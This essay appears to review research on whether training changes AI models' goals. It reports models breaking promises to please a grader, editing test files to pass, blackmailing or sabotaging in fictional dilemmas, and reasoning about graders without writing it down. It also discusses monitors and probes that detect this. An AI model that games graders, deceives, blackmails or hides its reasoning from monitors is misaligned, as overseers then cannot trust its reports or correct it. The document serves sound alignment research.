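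Using single quotation marks to please a grader does no harm, so the researchers also tested honesty. A model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the work. One copy of each checkpoint had learnt that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learnt the reverse.

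| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

When the early checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded completion rather than honesty, its odds of breaking its promise roughly doubled. The same belief multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by almost 70. The late checkpoint was also much more sensitive than the early one in a second test, which pressured them to falsify regulatory reports.

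The copy with the 9% result kept its promises while believing that its grader rewarded honesty and that its developer's leadership wanted the task done. The same checkpoint usually broke its promises when those beliefs were reversed. The 9% matters as much as the 87%, because someone who tested only that first copy would have concluded that it was fairly honest.

The documents also had an effect unrelated to the grader's preferences. After reading either set, the early checkpoint broke its promise much less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies think about honesty more. The percentages for each copy therefore don't show how often o3 would normally break a promise, and the evidence is the difference between the copies.

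On the stance reading, these results are evidence that the model's goal changed within the tested situations, because "it wants to satisfy the grader" predicts the late checkpoint's choices much better than the early one's. They also support a change on the dispositional reading, where a claim about reward-seeking summarises how the model's choices depend on its beliefs. On the representational reading, the evidence is only indirect. In one transcript, which the researchers selected because it was striking, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any lie as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run the tests, and decided to break its promise. Its network must have stored something about both authorities, but the researchers did not look for the internal state that made the model follow the grader's preference.

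The experiment also doesn't show whether o3 wanted the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, because both kinds of model behave the same way as long as a grader is present. In principle, the same method could distinguish them. If documents convinced a model that its scores no longer had consequences, a model that wanted approval only as a means would have no reason to keep seeking it.

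All this evidence about o3 comes from one training run of one model, and mostly from short programming tasks. It also relies on the assumption that training on the documents changed the model's beliefs and nothing else important. The researchers did not compare the models' behaviour before and after that training on a wide range of unrelated prompts, which would have helped to check the assumption.

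### Models that had learnt to cheat

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, retrained the language models gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks, rewarding them whenever the tests passed. Both models learnt to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. They might have learnt only this trick, or they might have acquired a more general goal of getting whatever graders reward.

Højmark and colleagues gave the original and retrained versions the same documents about coding style. On the short programming problems, the average gap in the grader's favour for one feature, the way of building lists, rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The retraining had therefore affected more than the behaviour it rewarded, since the documents did not mention editing tests and choosing between two ways of building a list has nothing to do with cheating.

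The difference between the two models matches the Redwood researchers' impression during training that gpt-oss-120b adopted reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly. On the promise-keeping task, though, the retrained Kimi K2.5 showed little or no increase, mainly because one of the three features almost never appeared in its code for that task. The documents were also about OpenAI, whose leadership Kimi K2.5 has no particular reason to obey.

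These results suggest that retraining meant only to improve a skill can change something that looks like a lasting goal. They also complicate attempts to train bad behaviour out of a model. If developers penalise a reward-seeking model for lying, it may come to care about honesty, or it may learn only that graders punish lies in that kind of conversation, and still lie where it thinks nobody is grading.

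Højmark and colleagues cite some early evidence of this from Schoen and others, who found that their alignment training carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Adding more varied training examples may not help, because a model that correctly anticipates its graders will score well on the new examples too, leaving the training algorithm nothing to correct.

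### Which training carried over to new situations?

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of retraining Anthropic's Claude models to behave better. They wanted to know which methods would also improve behaviour in situations unlike those in training, which is the main question on the dispositional reading.

The tests were fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI system working for an organisation reads emails showing that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it. It also learns that he is having an affair, so it could try to save itself by blackmailing him. Other tests gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs.

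Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on dilemmas very similar to the tests, using about 10,000 sample responses in which the AI behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. They then produced new responses in which the AI also discussed its values and explained why it wouldn't do the wrong thing. Finally, they tried conversations in which a *person* faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice.

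| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% or less |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of similar dilemmas, even though the AI never had to act in the advice conversations. It also took only about one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude wrote each response and then revised it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why. When the researchers left out the revision, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of runs.

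Kutasov and colleagues also compared the two approaches outside the tests, using an automated assessment of misbehaviour in many other situations. Training on similar dilemmas had nearly eliminated misbehaviour in the tests but did not reduce it in this assessment, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included the similar dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than later models such as Claude Opus 4.5. That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the released models also differed in other ways.

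The model trained on similar dilemmas therefore resembles the mouse that avoids cheese only when the light is on. Kutasov and colleagues point out that such training is risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without removing much of it.

It is less clear that any of this training changed a *goal*. The prompts in these tests gave the model its goal, which in one case was to serve American interests. Before the advice training, a model typically argued that it had to stop Kyle because it could not serve those interests once it had been wiped. After the training, the model still accepted the goal but wrote that the goal didn't justify using whatever means would achieve it. The training had changed what the model would do to pursue an assigned goal. We could describe this as a new goal of acting with integrity that competes with the old one, or as a limit on how the model pursues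 any goal, and the tests don't favour either description.

### Did training change Claude or the character in the story?

Another finding is relevant to which part of a chatbot has the goal. In one version of the sabotage test, the researchers changed the AI's name. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI had another name than when it was called Claude, although it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude.

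Kutasov and colleagues think that the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it by behaving as an AI in science fiction might. Earlier safety training consisted mostly of conversations and had not prepared the Claude character for tasks in which it acts by itself. If they are right, training had improved the character that users normally meet, but the model played a different one in the tests.

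They therefore tried to change how the network predicts AI characters in general will behave. They took a model straight after pretraining and trained it on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably, then gave it some ordinary conversational training. The best mixture cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail.

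This result fits the persona selection model that Marks and colleagues proposed, in which training changes how likely each character is to appear, but it would also fit a change in how those characters behave. After training on documents, the model gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", and Kutasov and colleagues found the same kind of difference in Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who asked only about Claude's values might get a good description of a character that the model doesn't always play.

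Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that documents can also change what a model learns from later training. They first trained models on documents discussing a specification (a developer's description of how a model should behave), then trained them in good behaviour. Two models trained on documents about different specifications could acquire different values from identical training in good behaviour. So even a complete record of that later training may not show which values a model acquired from it.

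Developers typically follow such training with reinforcement learning, which could undo the improvements. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on a small Claude model by adding reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. The models that had read the constitutional documents kept their advantage and continued to improve. This is encouraging, but the later training favoured the same kind of behaviour as the documents. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating, as Redwood's models did.

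The documents may instead have taught Claude what its graders reward. They describe how Anthropic would like it to behave, so a model that cared only about its scores could use them to score higher. Applying the method of Højmark and colleagues before and after this training would help to distinguish the two explanations. If Claude had come to value good behaviour for its own sake, convincing it that a grader rewarded something else should change its behaviour less after the training than before.

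Good results in the original tests don't guarantee good behaviour in other settings. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes simulated workplaces in which AI agents altered records, hid a change to some code, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person who was acting for them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training of Anthropic's own models often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over, but their own failed attempts support Lindsey's view that developers can't assume it will.

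### Why do some traits spread during training?

Biologists use the Price equation to calculate how natural selection changes the average level of a trait in a population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning, with a model's attempts at its tasks in place of the animals. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / (average of *w*)

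where *z* is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is how strongly training reinforces the attempt. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if attempts with the trait tend to get more reinforcement than those without it.

Suppose a coding agent thinks about its grader in 20% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 90% of the time, while the others succeed 60% of the time. If training reinforces each kind of attempt in proportion to its success, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.048 and the average success rate is 0.66. The share of attempts in which the agent thinks about its grader therefore rises by 0.048 / 0.66, or about 7 points, to 27%. Real training algorithms adjust the weights in more complicated ways, but *Trait Hitchhiking* found that the equation tracked simulated training very well. Traits became more common when they were associated with reward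 and rarer when they were associated with failure.

If none of the attempts shows a trait, the trait's covariance with reward is zero and training can't select for or against it. In the simulations, such traits stayed at zero even when they would have been linked to reward. The retrained mouse never visited a dark room during retraining, so retraining didn't select against approaching cheese in the dark. That behaviour could change only as a side effect of changes to weights that the mouse also uses in the light. The same applies to a chatbot's behaviour in any situation its training left out.

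The covariance is also zero if attempts with and without the trait earn the same reward. For example, an agent that writes good code to please its grader and one that writes it to help the user may earn the same reward. Training then favours neither motive, however long it continues. It starts to favour reward-seeking once graders make mistakes, because an agent that pays attention to the grader can exploit those mistakes.

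Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces the Trait Selection Decomposition framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Working out what the grader will reward is useful in every task, but a trick that exploits one badly written test earns reward only in tasks that use that test, so it gets less reinforcement when training includes many other tasks.

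This prediction is compatible with the finding of Kutasov and colleagues that varied training helps. They took simple conversations in which users make harmful requests, added descriptions of software tools that the model didn't need, and varied the developer's instructions more. Behaviour in the dilemma tests then improved faster. Varied training favours any disposition that succeeds across all the training situations. If graders consistently reward good behaviour, general dispositions to behave well and to please graders will both succeed. Developers can't tell which of these the variety has strengthened from tests in which the model behaves well under supervision.

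### What changes inside the network?

Only a comparison of a model's internals before and after retraining can directly show whether it still represents an old goal. Studies in 2023 and 2024 found cases in which retraining had left an old mechanism in place and the network had learnt to bypass it.

More recent work has followed internal states through the training of much larger models. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic used linear probes on Claude Fable 5 and found that the network represented tasks differently depending on how easy they were to cheat on. This difference grew during training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders, which Anthropic detected from its activations. Steering the activations away from the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training.

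This is better evidence on the representational reading than the behavioural experiments provide. The state has content, it became more prominent with training, and changing it affected what the model did. But it could still be a belief rather than a goal. A model whose only goal was to help its users might also represent the grader, because how a task is scored often indicates what the user wants. That model might also earn less reward if researchers suppressed the representation.

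Written reasoning is becoming less useful for settling such questions. Anthropic also examined Claude Opus 4.8 during training, in cases where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor reading the model's activations still found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of the sampled attempts. Lindsey reports that the more recent Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

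Researchers could look for a desire by combining probes with the paired documents. The copies of o3 that learnt opposite things about the grader should differ in the states that represent what it rewards. A desire to satisfy the grader should be the same in both, since it doesn't depend on what the grader rewards. A state would be a good candidate for a goal that training had strengthened if it kept its meaning between checkpoints, if it was weak in the early one and equally strong in both copies of the late one, and if suppressing it made both copies stop following the grader.
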